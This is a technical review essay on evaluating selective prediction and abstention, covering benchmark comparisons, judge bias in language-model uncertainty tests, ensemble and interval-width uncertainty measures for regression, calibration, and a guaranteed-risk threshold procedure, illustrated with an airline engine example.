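Before 2024, comparisons of selective classifiers covered at most seven methods and ten data sets, mostly of images. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on 20 image and 24 tabular data sets. Some methods add an "abstain" class to the network, some train a separate output for accepting or rejecting inputs, and others compute a confidence score from a classifier's outputs.

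They used one network architecture per data set, tuned the settings, and chose thresholds on separate data for seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. They then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each test set and ranked the methods by relative error, which is the selective error divided by the error of always guessing the most common class on the same accepted inputs.

An ensemble of ten networks, with the average of their largest output probabilities as its confidence score, had the best average rank at every coverage reported, but at each coverage at least nine other methods were not significantly different from it. Pugnana and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best and that claims of superiority deserve caution.

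This doesn't show that the methods are equally good. With 18 methods and 24 two-class data sets, each counted once, the significance test detects a difference only when two methods' average ranks are more than five places apart, so it would usually miss a real but modest advantage.

The relative errors on data with more than two classes show how much the predictors mattered. REG and SELE, two methods from Franc and colleagues, train the classifier on half the training data and use the other half to learn where it makes errors.

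| Method | Relative error at 99% coverage | Relative error at 70% coverage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average largest probability | 0.182 | 0.117 | 36% |
| Single network, largest probability | 0.197 | 0.127 | 36% |
| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 | 14% |
| REG | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0% |

At 99% coverage the systems reject almost nothing, so the differences there come mainly from the predictors. The ensemble starts about 8% below the single network and is still about 8% below it at 70% coverage, so its lead seems to come from better predictions rather than better rejections. REG and SELE start well behind, as expected given that their classifiers were trained on half as much data, but they also gain less from rejecting inputs. An average rank combines both disadvantages.

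The relative error penalises methods that reject the rare class. Suppose two methods both have a selective error of 5%, but the rarer of two classes makes up 20% of the inputs one method accepts and 10% of those the other accepts. Their relative errors are 0.25 (5/20) and 0.5 (5/10). The penalty may be desirable, but a reader who expects a plain error rate would not notice it.

Many methods reject the rare class disproportionately often. On seven data sets where that class made up at most a quarter of the inputs, 11 of the 18 methods more than halved its share among accepted inputs at 70% coverage. Two methods designed to preserve the separation between the classes kept its share roughly constant. They rank the inputs by a different criterion, and a table that ranks methods by error doesn't show this advantage.

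Pugnana and colleagues also tested the image classifiers on pictures made of random pixels, which they should always reject. The winning ensemble accepted 35% of them on average. The same ensemble with an entropy score accepted 22%, the lowest share of any method. On ordinary errors, however, the entropy version was significantly worse than the leaders at some coverages. Both methods used the same networks, so the choice of measure alone reversed the result. The results also depended on the dataset. On one made up of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the random pictures, while the entropy score and REG rejected every one.

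Later large comparisons vary things that this benchmark held fixed. For instance, Paplhám and colleagues changed the training labels in their comparison of fourteen methods, and several studies of language models changed how answers are marked.

### When the marking is wrong

Wrong or ambiguous labels can distort a risk-coverage curve, as they did in Traub and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. The problem is larger with language models because a correct answer can take many forms. If the reference answer is "Paris", a program has to classify "The capital of France is Paris" as right or wrong.

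*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automatic judge to grade answers, and only 14 of those compared the judge with people. Some judges count the words an answer shares with the reference, while others use a second language model.

Some marking errors do little harm. Suppose a judge marks a right answer wrong with probability $\alpha$ and a wrong answer right with probability $\beta$, regardless of the uncertainty score. Because the AURC weights average one, the expected AURC becomes

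$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,\text{AURC}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, true areas of 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.18 and 0.22. The ranking stays the same, but the difference is smaller and takes more data to detect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for $\text{AUROC}_f$, which random marking errors pull towards 0.5.

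Such errors matter more when the goal is to measure absolute risk. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a system that answers only when it is certain to be right will still appear wrong on 10% of its answers.

The ranking can change when the judge's mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty measure. Santilli and colleagues identify answer length as one such factor. A common word-overlap score, ROUGE-L, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches, and a judge with the usual threshold of 0.5 marks it wrong.

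Some uncertainty measures use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a one-word answer gets 0.9 and a six-word answer gets 0.53, so the long answer gets a higher uncertainty score. If the judge then marks the long answer wrong when it is correct, the measure scores better on the benchmark even though the model made no error.

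Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures on four language models of about seven billion parameters, using four sets of questions and seven methods of judging whether an answer was correct. The ranking of the measures changed with the judging method. Using the answer's length as the uncertainty score did well when correctness was judged by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when it was judged by a language model. Four people also marked 450 answers each, and the language-model judges' labels matched theirs most closely.

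A language-model judge can introduce its own biases. For example, if the same model grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

Regression has a similar problem when the recorded outcomes contain errors. Suppose the airline's records of remaining life have random errors with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If $s^2$ is the same for every engine, it adds the same amount to every expected loss and to every measure's AURC, so the ranking stays the same in expectation. If one workshop keeps careless records, its engines have a higher $s^2$, and a measure will score better by flagging them even when their predictions are good.

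### How far a judge can move the ranking

Researchers can also favour a method through their choice of judge. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) deliberately picked the judge and settings that made each of fourteen measures look best. They compared how often each measure finished in the top three under those choices and under an average of several language-model judges.

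| Measure | Top three, average of judges | Top three, most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest word probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (based on the average log-probability per word) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

A researcher could benefit from this without cheating, just by trying a few common judges and keeping the one whose results look sensible.

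Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the score with several judges that use different models and instructions, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the score could reach 0.04, and averaging over four judges roughly halved it. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks whose answers a program can check exactly, such as some mathematics and coding problems.

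Ilia and Aziz measured how the labels affect individual rankings. They had people mark four language models' answers to 300 trivia questions, then ranked seven uncertainty measures for each of twelve combinations of model and question type. They repeated the ranking with automatic judges, which they grouped by how well their verdicts matched the human ones.

The measure that was best under human marking had an average rank of 1.7 under good judges and 4.4 under poor ones. Some decline is inevitable because the top measure can only move down. But if the poor judges had marked at random, every measure would have an average rank of 4. Splitting the twelve cases by the kind of measure that came first shows that the errors were not random.

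| Best measure under human marking | Cases | Rank, good judges | Rank, medium judges | Rank, poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the answer's probability | 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Any other | 9 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

(One of the nine cases had no medium judges.)

With poor judges, the probability-based measures stayed near the top and the others fell well below the middle. This looks like the shared bias that Santilli and colleagues describe. Length can't fully explain the result, since the winning measure already corrected for length in two of the three cases. The human rankings are also uncertain, because each is based on only 100 questions.

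### Language models at low target risk

Even with a trustworthy judge, the best measure can depend on the language model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of three to eight billion parameters on general trivia, biomedical questions and medical exam questions. One of its measures, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Another is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be correct.

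The table gives the $\text{AUROC}_f$ of both on the trivia questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

A paper that used only Llama would recommend semantic entropy, and one that used only Qwen would recommend the probe. Each comparison would be fair, because both measures are applied to the same predictor, but neither recommendation would hold in general.

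Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer, so many of its mistakes had zero semantic entropy, as did many of its correct answers. If 20% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring the selective risk below 20%, because entropy can't separate the answers within that group. The probe gave these answers different scores, and the wrong ones often scored as riskier.

The consequences were clearest for Ministral on the biomedical questions. Phillips and colleagues looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate at or below 15%, but with the entropy-based measures, no such threshold let the model answer a useful share of the questions. When they tuned a threshold to a strict target on separate data, the actual error rate stayed well above the target. A score that combined entropy with the probe came much closer to the target and let the model answer more questions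 at a low error rate.

The combined score improved the risk-coverage curve in most of the other comparisons. On the medical exam questions, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. Part of the combined score's advantage also comes from extra information, because the probe learns from answers marked right or wrong and semantic entropy needs no such labels. The strictest target error rate tested was 5%. Larger models may also fail in different ways.

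### Unanswerable questions are a different test

AbstentionBench (2025) and similar benchmarks test whether a language model declines questions that have no answer, such as "How many flights did the engine make?" when the engine is unspecified. Abstaining is correct however capable the model is, so the benchmark can score the decision directly.

Selective prediction mostly concerns questions that have an answer but that the model may get wrong. Whether the model should abstain depends on its chance of being right and on the error rate the user tolerates. A model could decline every unanswerable question and still fail to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. The reverse happened with the ensemble that ranked first on ordinary errors but accepted a third of the random pictures.

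### What a report must state for its ranking to be checked

A reader can check a ranking only if the report includes the following:

- the predictor behind each measure, and its loss at full coverage
- the amount of labelled data each method used, including any that trained the uncertainty measure, and how much tuning each method received
- the loss, the summary score, the range of coverages and the treatment of ties
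- results for each data set and each predictor, as well as the average rank
- who or what marked the answers, with the exact threshold or instructions
- how often the marking disagreed with people, counted separately for right and wrong answers and for high and low uncertainty
- intervals for the differences between measures, and whether they cover new training runs or only new test samples

The scores, losses and judge's verdicts for individual inputs are more useful than any of these summaries, because another researcher can use them to redraw the curves, replace the judge or apply a different score without running the models again.

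## What have abstention tests found in regression?

Regression errors vary in size and have units, whereas zero-one loss counts every mistake equally. Squared error can be arbitrarily large, so a few bad predictions can determine the result of an abstention test.

If 99 of 100 engine predictions are off by 10 flights and one is off by 300, that one accounts for 90% of the total squared error. The AURC is 109 if an uncertainty measure ranks that prediction as the most uncertain and about 737 if the measure ranks it in the middle, regardless of how the others are ordered. With zero-one loss, changing the rank of a single mistake among 100 predictions can change the AURC by at most about 0.05.

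### Squared error and absolute error can disagree

The choice of loss can also reverse the ranking of two uncertainty measures. In the five-engine example, the predictions for engines a to e are off by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 flights. Measure P has the better AUGRC with squared error, but measure Q does with absolute error.

| Loss | AUGRC, P | AUGRC, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| Absolute error | 0.72 | 0.68 |

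Q's main mistake, putting engine e third, counts as 9 with squared error but only 3 with absolute error. The airline should choose the loss based on how bad different errors are. Absolute error is right if being off by 30 flights is three times as bad as being off by 10, and squared error is right if it is nine times as bad.

*UQGNN* (2025), a paper on forecasting several quantities across places and times, plots mean absolute error against coverage. The error rises with coverage when the model rejects the most uncertain samples first, and stays almost flat when it rejects samples without using uncertainty. The paper concludes that its uncertainty estimates are effective, but a rising curve only shows that they rank samples by error better than chance. If a model is usually off by about 10% of the true value, rejecting the largest predictions first would also give a rising curve.

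### Uncertainty measures from an ensemble

Many regression studies use an ensemble of $M$ networks, each of which outputs a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The system predicts the average of the means, $\mu_*$. The variance of the combined distribution is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{mean predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

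The average of the networks' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means, which measures how much the networks disagree, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) derive a larger family of measures in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* by adapting the method that Hofman and colleagues used for classification. Unlike the original method, their main version uses the forecast of a single network instead of the average of all the networks. The total uncertainty is then the expected score averaged over all pairs of networks, where one network makes the forecast and the other is treated as the truth.

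They apply this recipe to four scoring rules. Squared error looks only at the mean of the forecast. The logarithmic score leads to differential entropy, $-\int p(y)\ln p(y)\,dy$, which is the continuous version of the entropy used in classification. The quadratic score is a continuous version of the Brier loss. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step at the actual outcome $y$:

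$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(t) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le t\}\big)^2\,dt.$$

It is in the units of the outcome, here flights, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

The table gives the main measures for two engines, using an ensemble of two networks. For engine 1, the networks predict 130 and 150 flights, both with a standard deviation of 20. For engine 2, they predict 132 and 148, both with a standard deviation of 10. In the CRPS formula, $h(m, s)$ is the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. It equals $2s\,\phi(m/s) + m\,(2\Phi(m/s) - 1)$, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions.

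| Measure | Formula | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted variance | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ | 400 | 100 |
| Variance of the means | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i-\mu_*)^2$ | 100 | 64 |
| Their sum | $\sigma_*^2$ | 500 | 164 |
| Differential entropy of one normal with variance $\sigma_*^2$ | $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_*^2)$ | 4.53 | 3.97 |
| Logarithmic, aleatoric | $\frac{1}{2M}\sum_i \ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_i^2)$ | 4.41 | 3.72 |
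| Logarithmic, epistemic | $\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\frac{\sigma_j^2+(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_i^2}-1\Big]$ | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| CRPS, aleatoric | $\frac{1}{M\sqrt{\pi}}\sum_i \sigma_i$ | 11.28 | 5.64 |
| CRPS, epistemic | $\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[h\big(\mu_i-\mu_j,\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}\big)-\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big]$ | 2.71 | 3.27 |
| CRPS, total | Sum of the two CRPS parts | 13.99 | 8.91 |

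Most of the measures rank engine 1 first for inspection. The epistemic measures derived from the logarithmic score and the CRPS rank engine 2 first, although its expected squared error is only a third of engine 1's.

For normal forecasts, variance, differential entropy and CRPS entropy, $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, all rise together, so abstaining by any of them rejects the same inputs. The measures can rank inputs differently only when the forecasts differ in shape. The optimal rule in *Distributional regression with reject option* uses the general CRPS entropy, $\int F(t)(1-F(t))\,dt$. If an engine is equally likely to last 120 or 160 flights, its forecast has a variance of 400 and a CRPS entropy of 10. A normal forecast for a second engine, with a standard deviation of 18 flights, has a lower variance, 324, but a higher CRPS entropy, 10.2. An airline should reject the first engine's forecast first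 if it scores predictions by squared error, but the second engine's first if it scores whole forecasts by CRPS.

### A test on seven image tasks

Fishkov and colleagues tested their measures on seven tasks in which a network estimates a number from an image. Two tasks used small artificial images, in which the network counted dots or estimated the angle of an arrow. The other five used crops of street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, and the network estimated how many pixels showed street, building, sky, car or vegetation. Each ensemble had ten networks, and the task loss was squared error.

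They call their summary score a prediction rejection ratio and cite *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. In that paper, 1 is optimal and higher is better, but they mark lower values as better and report results from 0.04 to 1.06. They don't give a formula. The values look like a normalised AURC over coverages from 50% to 100%, with 0 for the oracle and 1 for a random ordering.

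The table gives the averages over the seven tasks. The stated deviations are 0.006 or 0.007 throughout.

| Scoring rule | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.320 | 0.357 | 0.325 |
| CRPS | 0.318 | 0.356 | 0.339 |
| Logarithmic | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.397 |
| Quadratic | 0.319 | 0.356 | 0.514 |

Total uncertainty did best under every rule, although its advantage over epistemic uncertainty under squared error is within one stated deviation. With the logarithmic score, total uncertainty beats aleatoric by about five deviations and epistemic by more than ten. The four totals differ by at most 0.005, which is less than one deviation.

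Fishkov and colleagues don't say what the deviations measure, so "several deviations" is a rough guide rather than a significance test. Also, all the measures score the same ensembles, so intervals for the differences between the measures could be narrower than the separate deviations suggest.

They recommend the pairwise total, and the CRPS version has the best average. This supports using total uncertainty but gives little reason to prefer one scoring rule over another. In theory the squared-error total should do best, because squared error is the task loss, but it trails the CRPS total by only 0.002. Hofman and colleagues found the same pattern in classification, where total uncertainty was clearly ahead and matching it to the loss helped little.

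The squared-error total in the table counts the variance of the means twice, unlike the usual $\sigma_*^2$, because the recipe scores the prediction of one network rather than the average prediction. The doubled version scored 0.320, slightly better than 0.327 for the usual sum. It was better on all seven tasks, but by more than the stated deviation only for dots and cars. Networks trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes, and their disagreement can't reveal those. Doubling the variance of the means may partly correct for this, but the gain is small, and there is no reason to expect that two is the right factor elsewhere.

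### Why some epistemic measures did so badly

The epistemic scores get steadily worse from squared error to the quadratic score, and the formulas suggest why. Suppose that all the networks in an ensemble state the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that their means differ little compared with $\sigma$. Let $V$ be the variance of the means. Up to a constant factor, the four epistemic measures are then

$$V, \qquad \frac{V}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{V}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{V}{\sigma^3}$$

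for squared error, CRPS, the logarithmic score and the quadratic score respectively. The expected squared error rises with $\sigma$, but the last three measures fall with it. They treat a given disagreement as less important where the stated noise is high, which is the opposite of what abstention under squared error needs. This is what happened with engines 1 and 2 above.

The measures rank in the same order on each of the seven tasks, except that squared error and CRPS tie on vegetation. On the street task, for example, the four measures scored 0.238, 0.295, 0.479 and 0.896. The logarithmic measure was still among the best at a different task, detecting images from other data sets.

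The variance of the means, on the other hand, did nearly as well as the total, and better on some tasks.

| Task | CRPS, total | Mean predicted variance | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.685 |
| Arrow | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.753 |
| Street | 0.203 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| Building | 0.227 | 0.270 | 0.229 |
| Sky | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Car | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.141 |
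| Vegetation | 0.200 | 0.272 | 0.187 |

These tasks favour an epistemic measure because their labels contain little noise. The picture determines the number of dots and, apart from ambiguous edges, the pixel count, so most of the expected loss should be model error. These results don't show that disagreement would work where labels are noisier, such as for an airline whose identical-looking engines wear out at very different times.

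The dots task also shows that the "aleatoric" estimate, the mean predicted variance, can include a good deal of model error despite its name. The task has essentially no true aleatoric uncertainty, yet this estimate ranks the errors better than the variance of the means does. Training pushes each network to predict a large variance wherever its errors are large, whatever their cause. If the dots in crowded pictures are hard to count, the predicted variance will be high for those pictures.

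### Interval width and conformal prediction

Another approach uses the width of a prediction interval as the uncertainty measure. An early example is Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*. They objected that conditional variance, the usual choice at the time, ignores the biases of the particular model. They turned to conformal prediction, a method that adjusts intervals until they contain the true value at a chosen rate. Their procedure has four steps:

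1. Train a model to predict a lower bound $b_{\text{lo}}(x)$ and an upper bound $b_{\text{hi}}(x)$.
2. On separate calibration data, measure how far each true value lies outside its interval, counting the distance as negative if it lies inside.
3. Take roughly the 95th percentile of these distances, $q$.
4. Move both bounds outwards by $q$ and reject the inputs with the widest intervals.

The uncertainty score is therefore

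$$W(x) = b_{\text{hi}}(x) - b_{\text{lo}}(x) + 2q.$$

Since $q$ is the same for every input, it can't change their order. If two engines have raw widths of 40 and 60 flights and $q$ is 5, the adjusted widths are 50 and 70. At any fixed coverage, the conformal score rejects the same engines as the raw width. The calibration step uses the model's errors only to set one number for the whole fleet, so any advantage in an abstention test must come from the width.

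Their criticism of conditional variance is partly right. They correctly say that the true variance of the outcome leaves out model error. They also say that it may fail when the noise changes from input to input, but conditional variance is informative in exactly that case, and only a poor estimate of it would miss the change.

Sokol and colleagues also distrust the area under the curve, because a method with a smaller area can have a worse best compromise between error and coverage. They divide each mean squared error by the largest value that any competing method reaches, which gives a normalised error $e(c)$ at coverage $c$. Each method's score is then its closest approach to full coverage with zero error:

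$$d = \min_c \sqrt{(1-c)^2 + e(c)^2}.$$

Unlike an area, this picks out one operating point. But it also treats losing 10 percentage points of coverage as being as bad as an error of 10% of the largest value, and the airline may not agree. The result can also depend on a measure that nobody would use. Suppose one measure's best point is an error of 600 at 90% coverage and another's is 300 at 60% coverage. If the largest error is 1,000, their distances are 0.61 and 0.50, so the second measure wins. If a third measure is added that is so bad its error reaches 2,000 at low coverage, the distances become 0.32 and 0.43, and the first measure wins.

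One paper compared rejection by interval width with a rule that rejects the inputs with the highest estimated conditional variance, and with a method designed for fairness between groups. The main test used four data sets, on crime, reoffending, insurance and law students, and three kinds of predictor. All the rejection methods used the same predictions. At coverages of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, interval width had the lowest error in 37 of 48 comparisons. Eight of its eleven losses came from one kind of predictor, XGBoost, on two of the data sets. It also did best on 20 of 25 further data sets. The results have no error bars, and the 48 comparisons overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 48 independent tests would be.

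A few large errors can strongly affect these comparisons. On the reoffending data with a neural network, the normalised error at 95% coverage was 0.347 for interval width, 0.435 for conditional variance and 0.468 for the fairness method. All three methods used the same predictions, so the 5% of cases that the width rule rejected must have accounted for at least a quarter of the total squared error.

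### Testing width against disagreement

Rubi and Katz (2026) tested interval width more broadly in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, using 18 tabular data sets and two image tasks. In one experiment, they trained ensembles of five networks that each output an interval and a point prediction inside it. They then ranked each ensemble's predictions once by interval width and once by how much the networks' point predictions disagreed. Ranking by width gave a lower root mean squared error than ranking by disagreement on 18 of the 20 tasks.

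This seems to contradict the image study, where disagreement nearly matched the best measures. Noise in the data is a likely reason. Rubi and Katz found that disagreement did worse relative to width on tasks where error size varied more between inputs (a rank correlation of −0.87). We would expect this if much of the variation came from noise, which disagreement doesn't measure. The two studies also differ in the number of networks, the kind of output and the range of coverages, so noise may not be the only reason.

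Width has another advantage in this experiment. The point prediction lies inside the interval, so if the true value does too, the error can't exceed the width. For example, if an interval runs from 120 to 160 flights and contains the true value, the prediction is off by at most 40. Rejecting wide intervals therefore tends to remove large errors.

Rejecting the predictions with the widest intervals doesn't remove the interval misses, because narrow intervals miss the true value more often. Width identified large point errors with an AUROC of 0.72, but its AUROC for interval misses was 0.38, which is worse than chance. Width may be adequate for an airline that uses only the point prediction, but an airline that relies on the interval, perhaps to decide how early to order spare parts, would reject many of the engines whose intervals were right.

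### Learning when to abstain

Rubi and Katz propose training the rejection rule together with the predictor. Extra outputs, called gates, learn to accept inputs on which the interval and the prediction are good. When both were applied to the same predictions, a learned gate had a lower area than interval width on all 20 tasks, and it closed a median 59% of the gap between width and the oracle on root mean squared error. The gain was smallest where error size varied little, because ordering by width was already close to the best order.

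The comparison favours the gate somewhat, even though both rules use the same predictions. Joint training makes the predictor concentrate on the inputs the gate will accept, so its errors fall on the inputs the gate rejects. When Rubi and Katz trained a gate for an already trained predictor, the results were a median 5.6% worse, and worse on 15 of the 18 tabular data sets. Some of the gain therefore depends on retraining the predictor, and an airline that has to keep its current model may not get that part.

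SelectiveNet, an older method that learns when to reject but gives no intervals, had a lower error than the newer method on two of the tabular data sets at 70% coverage and tied with it on two more. It also did better at estimating ages from photographs, with a mean absolute error of 6.3 years against 7.6 at 70% to 80% coverage.

The benefit of abstention depends heavily on the data. When the new method answered about 55% of inputs, its root mean squared error was 7.5% to 87.5% lower than that of an ordinary interval model that answered every input, with a median reduction of 31%. The reductions were largest where a minority of inputs accounted for most of the error.

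### Choosing a measure when the data are familiar

The sum of the mean predicted variance and the variance of the means is a sensible default for an airline whose next engines resemble its test engines. It follows from the loss, can be computed from the existing ensemble, and came within 0.01 of the best measure in the image study. Switching to the CRPS total is reasonable but unlikely to change much. The variance of the means alone is riskier because it can do badly when noise varies from engine to engine, even if it does well on clean labels.

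The airline should still try the predicted variance of a single network and the width of a prediction interval, which take little compute and are sometimes hard to outperform. If it can retrain its predictor and has many past engines with known lifetimes, a learned gate is also worth testing. It should compare all of them on held-out engines, at the coverage it intends to use and with a loss that reflects its costs. It should then repeat the comparison without the few engines that have the largest errors. If a different measure then performs best, the test mostly measured how the candidates ranked those few engines, and the airline needs more data before it chooses.

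## Can a measure order errors well and still misstate their size?

An abstention test uses an uncertainty measure only to sort inputs, so a measure can get the best possible score even if all its values are ten times too small. An airline that decides whether to inspect an engine by comparing those values with the price of an inspection will then trust the model on far too many engines.

### Why the curve cannot test calibration

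If $u$ is an uncertainty measure and $h$ is a strictly increasing function, then $v(x) = h(u(x))$ is a second measure that ranks errors exactly as $u$ does. For any two engines $a$ and $b$, $u(a) < u(b)$ exactly when $v(a) < v(b)$, and the same engines tie under both measures. The risk at each coverage level depends only on the losses in that order, so the two measures have identical risk-coverage curves. AURC, AUGRC and every other score computed from the curve are therefore also identical.

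Changing an uncertainty measure's values can ruin its calibration even if their order stays the same. Suppose $u$ is a calibrated variance. Dividing every value by ten turns a correct 400 into 40, and taking natural logarithms turns it into about 6. All three versions have the same selective prediction curve, but only the first is calibrated, and we can't identify which one that is from the curve or from anything computed from the curve.

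The proof covers a function applied to the finished score, but rescaling one part of the score can change the order. In the earlier example with two engine types, doubling the model-error part raises the new type's total from 3 to 5, above the old type's 4.

### What a wrong scale costs

Suppose models A and B make the same predictions for three engines, with expected squared errors of 1, 4 and 9, and an inspection costs 2 in the same units. A reports the expected squared errors correctly, and B reports a tenth of each. Both answer whenever the value they report is at most 2.

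| Expected squared error | A reports | Cost with A | B reports | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (answers) | 0.1 | 1 (answers) |
| 4 | 4 | 2 (abstains) | 0.4 | 4 (answers) |
| 9 | 9 | 2 (abstains) | 0.9 | 9 (answers) |
| Average | | 1.67 | | 4.67 |

The two models have the same risk-coverage curve, with values of 1, 2.5 and 4.67. But using B costs almost three times as much as using A, and more than twice as much as sending every engine to the inspector, which costs 2. A metric that applied each model's own threshold and included the cost of abstentions would distinguish them.

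Franc and colleagues showed that the ordering is still enough to build the optimal rule, but the rule also needs a threshold, which here is the abstention cost. Comparing a score directly with that cost makes sense only if the score is in the same units as the loss.

Overstating the errors does less damage than understating them. If B instead reported ten times the true values, it would abstain on all three engines and pay 2. In general, a model that never understates its expected loss answers only when that loss is at most the inspection fee, so on average it does no worse than never answering. A model that understates its expected loss can do worse than never answering by any amount.

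### Calibrated but useless for rejection

Model C makes the same predictions and assigns a variance of 4.67 to every engine. The average squared error over the three engines is 4.67, so C is calibrated. It also meets the stricter definition, which groups engines by stated variance, because all three are in one group.

C can't rank the engines, so its expected AURC is 4.67, the value for a random ordering, compared with 2.72 for A and B. But with an inspection fee of 2, C abstains every time and its cost is 2, less than half of B's, even though B orders the engines better.

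If the fee rises to 5, B and C both answer for every engine, and each has an average loss of 4.67. A answers for the first two and abstains on the third, so its average loss is $(1+4+5)/3 = 3.33$. A model needs both the right order and the right scale to choose well between answering and abstaining at every fee.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The airline can repair B without retraining it. It needs some engines with known remaining lives that it used neither for training nor for the final test. It sorts these $n$ engines by B's score and computes, for every $k$, the average cost of answering for the $k$ most certain and inspecting the rest:

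$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_{(j)} + \lambda\,(n-k)\Big).$$

The sum of losses divided by $n$ is the generalised risk, and the rest of the cost is for inspection. The expected cost for the three engines is 2 for $k=0$, 1.67 for $k=1$, 2.33 for $k=2$ and 4.67 for $k=3$. The cost is lowest at $k=1$, so any threshold from 0.1 up to, but not including, 0.4 makes B act exactly like A. The same procedure can't help C much, because a single threshold on a constant score accepts either everything or nothing.

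A new threshold corrects the decision for only one fee, so the airline must choose another threshold if the fee changes. The airline can instead correct the scores. The mean squared error divided by B's mean score is $4.67/0.467 = 10$, and multiplying every score by ten gives the correct values. A single factor isn't enough if B's scores are too low for some engines and too high for others. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from score to squared error, can correct any distortion that preserves the order. Both corrections can fail if later engines come from different conditions.

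Choosing a threshold this way also tends to underestimate risk. If the airline picks the highest coverage at which the observed risk is below its target, the choice depends partly on luck in the held-out sample, and the true risk will often be above the target, as it was for Phillips and colleagues' language models.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a procedure, called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), that allows for this luck. The user supplies a trained predictor, an uncertainty measure, a target risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$. The procedure looks for a threshold such that

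$$\mathbb{P}(\text{selective risk} > r^*) < \delta.$$

Selective risk here means the true error rate over all the inputs the system would ever answer. The probability is over draws of the held-out engines, which serve as a calibration set.

SGR requires a zero-one loss, so suppose the airline counts a prediction as an error if it is off by more than 30 flights. With $m$ calibration engines, the procedure is as follows:

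1. Sort the engines by uncertainty and start with the threshold that accepts about half of them.
2. Count the accepted engines, $n_\tau$, and the errors among them, $e$.
3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $e$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$, by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n_\tau}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n_\tau-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}.$$
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a threshold that accepts more engines. Otherwise try one that accepts fewer.
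5. Halve the range each time, and stop after $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ tests.

Suppose the airline has 1,000 calibration engines, a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$. It then makes ten tests, each with a probability of 0.005. The first five might go like this:

| Engines answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound $b$ | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 4.8% | Accept more |
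| 750 | 45 | 6.0% | 8.6% | Accept fewer |
| 625 | 22 | 3.5% | 5.9% | Accept fewer |
| 562 | 16 | 2.8% | 5.2% | Accept fewer |
| 531 | 13 | 2.4% | 4.7% | Accept more |

The other five tests narrow the choice to between 531 and 562 engines. If the airline had tuned the observed error rate to 5% without the guarantee, it would have answered for about 700, so the guarantee lowers its coverage by about 15 percentage points.

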